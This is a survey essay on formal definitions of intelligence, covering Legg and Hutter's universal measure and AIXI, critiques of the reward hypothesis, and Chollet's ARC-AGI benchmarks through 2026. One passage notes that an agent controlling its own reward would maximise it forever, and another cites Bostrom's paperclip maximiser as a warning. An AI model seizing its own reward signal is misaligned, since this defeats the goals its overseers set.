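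## Legg and Hutter: intelligence as success across many environments

Li expects AI research to work out what intelligence is. Legg and Hutter proposed an answer in 2007, in the form of an equation. Legg later co-founded DeepMind, now owned by Google, and Hutter has since joined him there.

Legg and Hutter condensed the definitions they had collected into an informal one, which equates intelligence with how well an agent can achieve its goals "in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that acts, such as a program, a rat or a person. An environment is whatever the agent has to deal with, such as a game or a maze.

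A measure of intelligence meant for every possible agent cannot rely on language to explain the goal, because some agents, like dogs, would not understand the explanation. Legg and Hutter instead use rewards, as animal trainers do. After each action, the environment sends the agent an observation and a number, the reward. The agent's only fixed goal is to collect as much reward as it can, so a tester can set it any task by choosing what earns the reward. This is the standard set-up of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards by trial and error.

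In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone tosses two coins and the agent guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess earns a dollar. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one every time. If they are biased, an intelligent agent will notice after some rounds and change its guess.

### The formula

Legg and Hutter define the universal intelligence of an agent as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

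where the sum runs over every environment μ in a very large set.

The formula represents the agent only by its policy, π. This is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action, or a probability for each possible action. How the agent arrives at the action does not affect the result.

The environment, μ, is also a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward, given what has happened so far. The set contains every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, subject to one restriction on rewards. These environments can still be random, like the coin game. Legg and Hutter argue that the restriction to computable environments is minor, because no known law of physics violates it.

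V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of policy π in environment μ. To define it, Legg and Hutter had to decide how to weigh early reward against late reward. Suppose one agent quickly learns to earn 0.9 per round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the first has about 90 and the second only 36, but after 1,000 rounds the second is ahead. Legg and Hutter avoided choosing a discount rate by admitting only environments in which total reward never exceeds 1. The weighting of early and late reward is then built into each environment, and V always lies between 0 and 1.

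K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, whereas the results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the full list.

The term 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, and each extra bit of description halves it. The weights have to be unequal, since infinitely many equal weights can't add up to a finite positive number. Unequal weights also answer a common objection, based on the "no free lunch" theorems, that all agents do equally well on average, because those theorems assume equal weights.

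Legg and Hutter give more weight to simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6, 8, and its next number is 58. The correct answer on an intelligence test is 10, so these tests already reward the use of Occam's razor, and giving simple environments more weight does the same.

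An intelligent choice can still turn out badly. In another of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or No?" about each. Anyone who says yes gets the note, until the thirteenth, when the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. A player not intelligent enough to spot the pattern might survive. Such cases have less effect on the formula's score because a game with a hidden trap takes more bits to describe than the same game without one, and so gets less weight.

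*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor that justifies the weighting. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects more specifically that almost all environments need more than 100 bits to describe, yet an agent's score depends almost completely on those that need fewer. This may overstate the dependence, since there are so many environments with longer descriptions that their tiny weights can add up. But any single task that takes a long program to describe, as most human jobs surely would, has almost no effect on the score.

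### The agent with the highest score

*Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2000) described an ideal agent, now called AIXI. The intelligence measure later grew out of the mathematics of that agent.

AIXI starts by treating every computable environment μ as a hypothesis about which environment it is in, with weight 2^(−K(μ)). After every observation it updates the weights by Bayes' rule, which shifts weight towards the hypotheses that better predicted the observation. It then calculates the expected reward of every possible course of action, averaged across the weighted hypotheses, takes the first step of the best course, and repeats the process. This calculation includes the later reward that new information is likely to bring, so AIXI tries unfamiliar actions when that reward is large enough, without a separate instruction to explore.

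No agent can have a higher Υ than AIXI, because AIXI maximises the sum in the formula, but it will not do best in every environment. For example, a specialised chess program would beat AIXI at chess until AIXI had worked out the rules.

No computer can calculate Υ or run AIXI exactly, because both depend on K, which cannot be computed. To be sure that a program is the shortest one with a given output, you have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those will still be running when you check, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop. Hutter also described a cut-down version of AIXI that is at least as good as any other agent limited to programs of length l and computing time t. It needs time of the order of t · 2^l, so for programs of only 100 bits it is about 10³⁰ times slower than those agents.

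Legg and Hutter reply that they were offering a definition, not a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no regularities, although nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. If randomness meant passing some list of tests, anyone could design a patterned sequence that passes. Legg and Hutter's approach is the opposite of Boring's, which let the test define intelligence, and it allows people to ask whether a test is any good. A practical test would run an agent in a large sample of randomly generated environments. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) develops a test along these lines.

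### The choice of reference machine

A task that takes one line in one programming language may take twenty in another. Defining K therefore requires choosing a reference machine, which is in effect a programming language, and the formula does not specify which one.

Suppose there are only three environments and two agents.

| Environment | Length in language 1 | Length in language 2 | Agent 1's reward | Agent 2's reward |
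|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits | 5 bits | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| B | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| C | 5 bits | 2 bits | 0.1 | 0.9 |

In language 1, the weights of A, B and C are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32. Agent 1 scores 0.225 + 0.025 + 0.003, or about 0.253. Agent 2 scores 0.100 + 0.113 + 0.028, or about 0.241, so agent 1 ranks as more intelligent. In language 2, A and C swap lengths and therefore weights. Agent 1 falls to about 0.078 and agent 2 rises to 0.350, so the ranking reverses even though both agents behave exactly as before.

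Legg and Hutter knew about this problem. An interpreter lets any general-purpose language run programs written in another, so switching languages changes each length by at most the length of the interpreter. That change matters little when measuring the complexity of a very long string, but it matters much more here because each bit changes a weight by a factor of two. The swap in the example changes the lengths for A and C by only three bits, but it changes their weights eightfold.

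In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how badly the choice of reference machine can skew the weights. They take any policy that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing, and build an environment around it. As long as the agent follows the policy, this environment behaves exactly like the weighted mixture of all the others. The first time the agent deviates, its reward drops to zero forever, which they call "hell". They then choose a reference machine that makes this environment very short to describe, which gives it most of the weight.

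An AIXI that uses this machine starts out almost certain that any action will send it to hell. While it does nothing, its observations fit the strange environment exactly as well as the ordinary mixture, so they never weaken that belief. It could test the belief only by acting, and it acts only if it expects almost no reward from doing nothing.

The intimidated AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum when measured on an ordinary reference machine. Similarly, an ordinary AIXI scores close to zero on some reference machines. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, gets nearly the highest possible score on some reference machine. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is only a relative theory of intelligence.

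It is hard to dismiss such a perverse machine as one nobody would choose, because it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. Markus Müller tried in 2010 by imagining machines that simulate one another at random, with shorter interpreters more likely, and looking for a stable distribution among them, but no such distribution exists. Requiring a short interpreter between the chosen machine and some standard machine doesn't help either, because someone has to choose the standard and because a rigged machine can meet the requirement. A machine rigged to keep AIXI doing nothing until its prospects fall below a thousandth of the maximum reward needs only about ten extra bits to run programs written for the ordinary machine.

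Legg and Hutter had expected the choice of machine to matter little for highly intelligent agents, at least among simple machines. This is roughly true for pure prediction. A predictor that starts with odd weights sees the right answer after every guess, so using a different machine adds only a limited number of mistakes. But an agent that acts sees only the results of the actions it takes, so it may never discover that it was wrong about the others. Forcing AIXI to explore more reduces the influence of its starting weights, but Leike and Hutter point out that it then has to take actions it has good reason to think are extremely harmful or dangerous.

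The remaining reply is to accept that the choice is subjective. According to *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015), Ray Solomonoff, who invented this way of weighting hypotheses, once found an objective machine but rejected it because it contained no prior information, and he thought a learner *should* start with some. This seems right for a learner, but it considerably weakens the measure. People who design IQ tests have to decide how much weight to give vocabulary relative to arithmetic. Legg and Hutter hoped to avoid such decisions by using the mathematics of computation, but they make the same kind of decision when they choose a language.

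### Is reward the right currency?

A different objection is that a single number cannot express every goal. The opposing view, which the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton called the reward hypothesis, is that everything we mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected total of one numerical signal.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that representing a goal with a single number assumes that any two outcomes can be compared and that enough of one good can always make up for the loss of another. A single number can't represent the goals of someone who believes honesty and kindness can't be traded off at any rate. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses further difficulties, including attitudes to risk and goals with constraints. Suppose a delivery robot should be as fast as possible while keeping its chance of an accident below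 one in a thousand. The limit applies to a probability across all possible outcomes, but the robot receives reward only for the outcome that occurs. In general, no reward expresses such a limit exactly, although a large penalty for accidents may come close enough in practice.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) adds some biological evidence, citing findings that individual dopamine neurons respond to errors about different features of a situation, whereas a simple theory predicts that they all carry the same signal. The paper also concedes that having several drives does not refute the reward hypothesis, because a fixed rule could combine hunger, thirst and other drives into one number.

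Legg and Hutter admit another problem with their framework, in which the reward comes from the environment. The universe does not provide rewards, and in people the reward signal comes from inside. If an agent had complete control of its own reward, its best policy would be to give itself the maximum forever, which they compare to taking drugs.

Part of the theory works without reward. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to agents whose goals can be almost any continuous function of what they observe, and proves that a best policy still exists. The result is less useful for the measure than for AIXI, because it is unclear how to score agents with different goals on one scale. It also doesn't answer Ng's objection about image generators, which often have no clear environment.

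### Wang's definition: coping with too little

The AI researcher Pei Wang has a more basic objection, which is that AIXI has unlimited time to think. *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". In this view, an intelligent system has to act before it knows enough or has had time to find the best answer, and it uses its experience to act as well as it can.

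AIXI meets half of this condition. It starts out ignorant of its environment, but it never has to decide which possibilities are worth considering. Wang thinks intelligence is largely for making such decisions, so in his view AIXI would hardly count as intelligent, even though it has the highest possible universal intelligence.

Legg and Hutter had already answered an earlier version of the definition, calling the mention of limited resources "either superfluous, or wrong". They argue that it is superfluous if every real system has limited resources. It would be wrong if someone discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computing, because it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would be as intelligent as a person, and that its smaller brain would not make it more intelligent.

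The rat is a good example of how people use the word, but Wang cares at least as much about how a definition affects research. Someone who accepts universal intelligence will look for ways to approximate an ideal that ignores limits on computation, and hope that the approximations become practical to run. Someone who accepts Wang's definition will start with the shortage of knowledge and resources and study how a system should handle it, as Wang has done for decades with a reasoning program called NARS. A drawback of Wang's approach is that a system can adapt well and still accomplish little. A published reply, *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, accepts most of the definition but suggests that success at tasks should play a slightly larger role, as it does when people call an animal or a human expert intelligent.

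### "Reward is enough"

If intelligence is the ability to collect reward in many environments, then reinforcement learning is the natural way to build it. Silver, Singh and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) made a bold case for this approach in *Reward is enough*, proposing that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve to maximise reward.

"Reward is enough" replaces the enormous set of environments with a single rich one. In one of its examples, a squirrel acts to reduce its hunger. To do that well, it has to recognise good nuts, handle them, hide them, remember where they are and mislead other squirrels about the location. Perception, memory and social intelligence all follow from the one goal. Even a silly goal can require many abilities. An agent that receives +1 for every round pebble it collects might have to learn about tides, use tools, persuade people to help, and eventually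 found a company.

Silver and colleagues' best evidence was AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had treated openings, shape and endgames as separate problems and struggled to combine the solutions. AlphaZero learned them all together, and the same method worked for chess. Silver and colleagues also conjectured that a powerful enough agent, learning by trial and error in a complex enough world, would develop general intelligence. They offered no guarantee about how much experience the agent would need.

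Critics raised several objections to the thesis. Vamplew and colleagues (2021) argued in *Scalar reward is not enough* that agents need several separate rewards, for much the same reasons that people doubt the reward hypothesis. This objection is weaker than it seems, because Silver and colleagues distinguish the claim that rewards can express every goal from their own claim that pursuing almost any one reward will produce intelligence. The pebble collector, for example, would need its abilities even if a single number could not represent a goal such as kindness.

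Herbert Roitblat's criticism in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) is harder to answer. He called the thesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless", because its supporters mostly observe that known abilities are consistent with it. Almost any ability a squirrel has will look, after the fact, as though it helps the squirrel eat. Glukhov similarly concluded in *Reward is not enough* (2022) that maximising reward neither explains what we observe nor helps researchers think about intelligence. The conjecture about learning agents is easier to test, because people can build the agents. But as long as "enough" sets no limit on time or experience, a failure only shows that the agent needed more of both.

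### The programme in 2026

Developers build the most capable systems of 2026 by first training a large model to predict text and then using reinforcement learning. This order is surprising to anyone who expected a system to acquire language by pursuing a reward, such as one for collecting pebbles, in a rich environment. Silver and colleagues had said that prediction alone could not be enough, because it gives a system no way to choose actions, and that learning from human data might confine a system to what people already do. Developers have in effect accepted the first point by adding reinforcement learning.

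*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Legg and Hutter co-wrote, argues that the theory fits this recipe fairly well. AIXI consists of an ideal predictor and a planner that uses its predictions. Training ever larger models to predict ever more varied data moves them, in principle, towards the ideal predictor. The remaining step is to add planning and decision-making, through reinforcement learning or through software that lets a model search and plan. The argument also suggests that one answer to the reference-machine problem is to gather as much data as possible from sources that people care about, and let the data determine which environments count as simple.

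They acknowledge that the theory has not been the main driver of modern AI, and compare it to thermodynamics, which does not tell anyone how to build a car engine. It is unclear how far reinforcement learning teaches today's models to make decisions as the theory requires. The models remain weak at continual learning, very long tasks and robust planning. Reward may well become more important, because developers could run short of good text later this decade and need data that agents generate by acting. As of 2026, reward looks like a necessary part of training, but nobody has shown that it would have been enough without text.

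### Superintelligence without humans

On this measure, a more intelligent agent is one with a higher Υ. AIXI has the highest possible score, but the scale doesn't define a human level or a threshold for superintelligence. Because much of the human brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses, Legg and Hutter wondered whether people would score much higher than some existing learning algorithms.

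A machine could therefore outscore every human by excelling in thousands of tiny abstract games, yet be unable to do office work. This seriously limits the score's usefulness for judging when machines will overtake people. Genewein and colleagues take from the score the idea that intelligence is a continuum extending well beyond humans, but they do not use it literally. They define superintelligence by comparison with large groups of human experts.

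No computable agent can reach the maximum intelligence score, but Leike and Hutter prove that some come as close as one likes. Such an agent only needs to store AIXI's first moves in a table, provided that later rewards count for little. By this measure, a giant look-up table like the one Ned Block imagined would be almost as intelligent as anything can be, although nobody knows how to work out what to put in it.

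An agent with any goal could score highly, since the formula counts reward whatever earns it. Silver and colleagues used the pebble collector to show how much ability a trivial goal could produce. Glukhov notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already discussed the same kind of agent, one that maximises paperclips, and Bostrom meant it as a warning.

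## Chollet: intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. François Chollet, the creator of the popular neural network toolkit Keras, wrote it while working at Google. He would give no credit to the look-up table that scores well on Legg and Hutter's measure, because it learns nothing.

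### How developers buy skill

Chollet starts by observing that developers can raise a system's skill at a task without making it any better at learning. One way is for an engineer to solve the task, such as an IQ-test puzzle, and write the solution as a program. Doing so takes intelligence, but the resulting program is no more intelligent than a sheet of paper with a proof written on it.

Developers can also raise a system's skill by giving it more data. A program could store every situation it meets in a video game along with a good move, and in a new situation copy the move from the most similar one. It would barely generalise, but with unlimited recordings it could master any game. Chollet thought the deep-learning systems of 2019 worked in much this way. OpenAI Five, which beat top players at the video game Dota 2, had practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and could handle only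 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, non-champion players found reliable ways to beat it.

A person who plays chess well must be good at learning, but a chess program need not be, because its developers can give it skill through built-in knowledge or far more training data than a person could use. Chollet thinks critics were right not to call machines "intelligent" when they succeeded, because the intelligence on display was the engineers'.

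### The parts of the definition

Chollet's formula for the intelligence of a system is, in slightly simplified notation,

I = average over tasks of [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

The tasks come from a chosen scope. θ is the level of skill that counts as solving a task, and ω is the value that the person applying the formula assigns to reaching that level. The sum runs over every course of training C that gets the system to that level, and p(C) is the probability of each course. A system that reaches the level only some of the time therefore scores lower.

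Chollet disagrees on scope with Legg and Hutter, who wanted one scale for all possible agents. He thinks that human intelligence is broad but specialised, like human bodies, which can climb mountains and swim but could not survive on Venus. For example, people are nearly optimal at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but they do worse than a very simple rule at finding the longest. Chollet concludes that a scale has to refer to some set of tasks, and that human tasks are the only set we can assess at present.

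The other three terms, like Legg and Hutter's weights, use Kolmogorov complexity. Take the shortest program that solves the task.

- P, the system's prior knowledge, is the fraction of that program that the system already contains before training.
- E, its experience, adds up how much each new piece of data could have told a perfect learner about the solution, beyond what the system already knew.
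- GD, the generalisation difficulty, is the fraction of the solution that somebody would still have to write if they had the untrained system and the simplest program that does perfectly on the training examples.

Chollet illustrates generalisation difficulty with points on a line. The point −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 is labelled "true", so the simplest rule is that positive numbers are true. A new point, −0.1, is also true. The simple rule mislabels it, but a longer program that stores the earlier points and copies the label of the nearest one labels it correctly. If the simplest rule for the earlier points also worked on every new one, generalisation difficulty would be zero and the task would add nothing to the score. Chollet therefore gives credit only where the simplest fit to past data fails, whereas Legg and Hutter relied on Occam's razor.

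Suppose two systems reach the same score on a new game, one after ten examples and the other after ten million. A normal leaderboard would show a tie. Suppose also that both start with a fifth of the solution (P = 0.2) and that GD is 0.5 for both. The first system absorbs everything it sees, and each example supplies 0.08 of the solution, so E is 0.8 and the ratio GD / (P + E) is 0.5. The second absorbs so little that, on average, each example could still have taught a perfect learner a thousandth of the solution. Its E is 10,000 and its ratio is about 0.00005, so it is ten thousand times less intelligent at this task. The gap is smaller than the millionfold difference in examples because E measures the new information available in the examples, so an example that could teach the system nothing new adds nothing to E.

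A third system might also need only a few examples because its designer had built in 95% of the solution. P + E could then be about 1, as for the first system. But GD cannot exceed the missing 5%, so the ratio is at most about 0.05.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, for the same reason nobody can calculate Legg and Hutter's score. The formula also leaves out computing time, energy and risk, which Chollet says others may want to add. He presents it as a useful target for research, not as the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the definition, doubts that the broad everyday idea of intelligence reduces to skill-acquisition efficiency but accepts that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence.

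### An ARC puzzle

To make the definition usable, Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, later ARC-AGI-1), a set of 1,000 puzzles. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, each with an input and its output, followed by a test input. The solver has to construct the missing output, including its height and width, and get every cell right.

*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) discusses a puzzle in which each input is a three-by-three grid with one grey cell in every row, and each row of the output is a single colour. A solver might first notice that the grids stay the same size and then ask what could decide a row's colour. Input rows differ only in the position of the grey cell, so the solver can compare the demonstrations to find which colour goes with each position, say red for left, yellow for middle and green for right. The solver then applies this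 rule to the three rows of the test grid.

The puzzle requires no words or schooling. Chollet tried to assume only what developmental psychologists call Core Knowledge, which people seem to have from birth or soon after. It includes the ideas that objects hold together and persist, that some things act towards goals, that small numbers of things can be counted and compared, and that shapes have positions, symmetries, insides and outsides. Solvers must also prefer simple explanations. For example, the same demonstrations fit a rule that divides grids of any width into three regions, but hardly anyone would think of it.

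In 2019, each puzzle had been solved by at least one of three people with high IQs. A later study found that average human accuracy was 64% on the public evaluation puzzles. Chollet himself acknowledged that nobody had shown that ARC scores predicted anything else, that the puzzles might be solvable by unintelligent shortcuts, and that his hopes for the test might fail as the psychologist Allen Newell's hopes for chess had.

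### Three versions in seven years

A program that tried combinations of hand-written operations won the first competition, in 2020, with a score of about 20%. Scores on ARC-AGI-1 remained low until 2024, when the best competition entry reached 53.5%. That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7% on a cheaper setting and 87.5% on a more expensive one. Chollet called this "a genuine breakthrough" in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation he set up with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop to run the tests and competitions.

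OpenAI's o3 was expensive to run on the ARC-AGI puzzles, which take people about 30 seconds each. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, reports that running the cheaper setting on 400 public puzzles cost $6,677, or about $17 each. The other setting used about 172 times as much computing, which at the same rate would cost nearly $2,900 a puzzle.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the same format but required more steps of reasoning. More than 400 untrained people helped calibrate it, and its puzzles take people about five minutes each. The winner of that year's competition, which limits how much computing power entrants can use, scored 24%. On December 4, 2026, ARC Prize announced that four teams had passed its 85% target. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

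ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has a few keys, an undo button and sometimes a pointer. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and in the later ones players must combine what they learned in the earlier ones. The score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with people who are also new to the game. Thinking between moves does not affect the score. According to ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people could solve all the games, while the best AI systems scored below 1%.

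That lead lasted about six months. ARC Prize gives these scores for models it tested in October and November 2026:

| Model | Date | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 | November 17 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |
| Google Gemini 4 Carbon | November 10 | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 | November 9 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Thinking Machines Inkling 2 Small | November 5 | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
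| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | October 17 | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.8% |

ARC-AGI-3 scores depend partly on the software that connects the model to the game. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result to the official set-up, which discarded the model's reasoning after every move. The score tripled when OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and summarise older material. ARC Prize replied that everyone should take the test under the same conditions, but it now reports both kinds of result. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software, which lets a model keep only its own written notes, and 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2's perfect score also needed such features.

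The human score of 100% means that people could solve every game, not that a typical person solved them all. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public. For each level, it took the median number of moves among those who finished it.

### Did training and search get round the test?

An ARC score records how many new tasks a system solves after very little experience of each, which is not the quantity Chollet's formula defines. The score is informative about efficiency only if all test-takers start with roughly the same prior knowledge. Chollet wrote in 2019 that systems with more knowledge than the test assumes should not take it, and every large language model has more.

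ARC Prize itself suspects that developers, deliberately or not, gave their models skill at the first two versions by training them on many similar puzzles. Anyone can ask a model to invent ARC-like puzzles and solve them, check the answers by program, and train the model on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, few puzzles are really new to the model. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* cites a run in which Google's Gemini 3 received grids of bare numbers, with no mention of ARC, and wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, as they are in ARC. This shows that the model had learned ARC data well, but not how much that raised its score. Willison notes that o3 had also trained on the public training puzzles, which Chollet's original rules allowed.

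In the same post on o3's score, Chollet described o3 as searching through possible solutions written in ordinary language, guided by the trained network. His 2019 paper had recommended a similar approach to ARC, in which a program would combine basic operations into many candidate solutions and keep those that reproduce the demonstrations. Using search therefore does not evade his definition, which does not penalize a system for the amount of computing it uses. But search does make the result less impressive to anyone who thinks, as Wang does, that intelligence is largely for deciding which possibilities are worth considering.

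A system that scores much lower may still be more intelligent by Chollet's definition. In Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, a small network starts with random settings and trains only on ARC puzzles, for about an hour and a half on one graphics card. Its 44% is less than half of what the leading models score, but those models were first trained on a large part of the internet. Nobody can say which system is more intelligent in Chollet's sense, because nobody can measure how much of that training data is relevant to ARC.

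ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to measuring what Chollet defined, because it counts experience directly. Its designers required every game to differ from existing games and from one another. As a check, they treated two games as probably too similar if one program could solve both and be no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined. They also ran up to a million random moves to make sure nobody could pass the later levels by luck.

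With its memory features, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this surprised its staff, who had expected models to need far more exploration than people, even on games the models could solve. Once a model understood a game, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. Astra wrote itself notes in a private shorthand, recording where objects were and what each control did.

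The strongest models therefore seem to learn unfamiliar games from very little experience, which is much of the ability Chollet described. But these games are a narrow range of tasks, and Astra may have trained on many puzzle games. The lower rows of the table suggest that scores on the static puzzles did not predict this ability well. For example, Inkling 2 Small solves more than four-fifths of ARC-AGI-2 but almost nothing in ARC-AGI-3.

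### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, has led a series of studies on whether models solve such puzzles using the ideas the puzzles are about. Her group uses ConceptARC, a simpler set of 480 puzzles built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" or "above and below". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) still found a large gap between GPT-4 and people.

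Two years later the gap in accuracy had closed. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave three reasoning models the puzzles as grids of numbers. One of the models, o3, got 77% right, while people, who saw the puzzles as pictures, got 73%. But the researchers also asked for the rule behind each answer and sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the demonstrations in an unintended way, and those that were wrong.

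One puzzle requires the solver to remove the top and bottom objects. A person wrote almost exactly that. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule happens to fit the demonstrations, but it gave the wrong answer on the test grid, and it relies on colour numbers, which are arbitrary codes that people never see. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 got the right answer by picking the second-smallest of the least frequent numbers. The models' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's did.

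The models had the opposite problem when they saw images, often finding the right rule but failing to produce the right answer. o3's accuracy fell to 6%, or 29% if it could write and run programs, yet a substantial share of the rules the models stated were right. A model's stated rule may not be how it reached the answer, but the two agreed in more than 90% of the cases the researchers checked.

It is debatable whether an unintended rule counts against a system. Chollet's definition rewards solutions that generalise, however they are reached, so the colour-number rule is bad mainly because it will fail elsewhere. *PotARCin* tests this more directly. For each ARC-AGI-1 training puzzle, a model must write a program for the rule, judge whether new examples follow it, make up an example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from an output to a possible input. Five models from early 2026 solved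 between 63% and 89% of the puzzles in the usual way, but passed all five new tests on only 21% to 58%. On 50 new puzzles that the researchers wrote by hand, the models passed all five on 1% to 8%.

Part of that drop is arithmetic, since a model with an 85% chance of passing each test, independently of the others, would pass all five only 44% of the time. But someone who has grasped a rule should tend to pass all five together, and Beger and colleagues found that models often contradicted a rule they had just stated correctly. The results are hard to compare with human ability because the group did not give ordinary people the five tests. Most of the models also ran on low reasoning settings, and stronger models have since replaced them.

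### Why the test keeps changing

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, just as efficiently. It says its tests measure the "residual gap" between current AI and that goal, so each version has to target whatever machines still do badly. Critics can fairly call this a moving standard. The makers look for tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026), and whenever they find them, the test will show a gap, however much machines have improved. The test cannot measure how large that gap is as a share of everything people can learn.

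In ARC Prize's defence, its definition of AGI has stayed the same while the tests have changed, and the foundation said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It had also begun work on ARC-AGI-2 before o3's result. Maginative's *OpenAI's o3 Sets New Record, Scoring 87.5% on ARC-AGI Benchmark* reports that Chollet thought o3 might score under 30% on the new version, while a smart person would still score over 95%. The policy also implies that new tests will stop when the designers can no longer find anything that ordinary people learn easily and machines do not.

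Aguilera Briones makes a different complaint, that a definition tied to one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles. There is some evidence for this. Chollet speculated in 2019 that a human-level ARC solver could learn a wide range of human tasks from a handful of demonstrations. But in March 2026, with ARC-AGI-1 nearly solved, ARC Prize wrote that reasoning models worked well only where they had enough background knowledge and could check their answers exactly. If that was right, the first version had not measured what Chollet hoped. The games are broader, but they also have fixed rules and a definite way to win, and ARC Prize gives this as a reason not to call Astra AGI.

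### The research it encouraged

Chollet wanted to draw researchers away from building systems that beat people at single games, and the ARC Prize competitions have helped him do it. The 2024 and 2025 contests each attracted more than 1,400 teams. Entries have to run offline on limited hardware, so teams cannot win by renting more computing power.

The main advance of 2024 was test-time training. An ordinary model stops learning before anyone uses it, but a system with test-time training treats the few demonstrations in a puzzle as a training set, typically makes more examples by rotating the grids or swapping colours, and adjusts its network before it answers. In 2025 many entrants used refinement loops, in which a program proposes a solution, checks it against the demonstrations and revises it. One of the top-ranked 2026 systems learns without any retraining during the games. *No Silver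 Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes agents that test guesses about the rules with short bursts of moves and record in files which guesses they have confirmed or ruled out.

Chollet's favourite approach was program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs from examples. Case and Danger tried it without a neural network in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. Their program evolves short pieces of code that compress the demonstrations, with some help from hand-written detectors for shapes and patterns. It solved 13% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. When they added the neural network that had won in 2025, the combination scored 32%, more than either system alone. Chollet left Google in late 2024 and founded a company called Ndea with Knoop to pursue a similar approach,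 in which neural networks guide the search for programs.

### What superintelligence would be

By Chollet's definition, a superintelligent system would need much less experience than people to learn the same things, or would learn efficiently across a much wider range of tasks. In 2019 he saw no reason to treat human efficiency as an upper limit. But he describes intelligence as a kind of rate at which a learner converts information into skill, and this rate has a ceiling because even a perfect learner cannot extract more information from an example than the example contains. How far people are below that ceiling is an open question. Astra used half as many moves as the median player, which suggests that there is some room to improve on human efficiency even in simple games.

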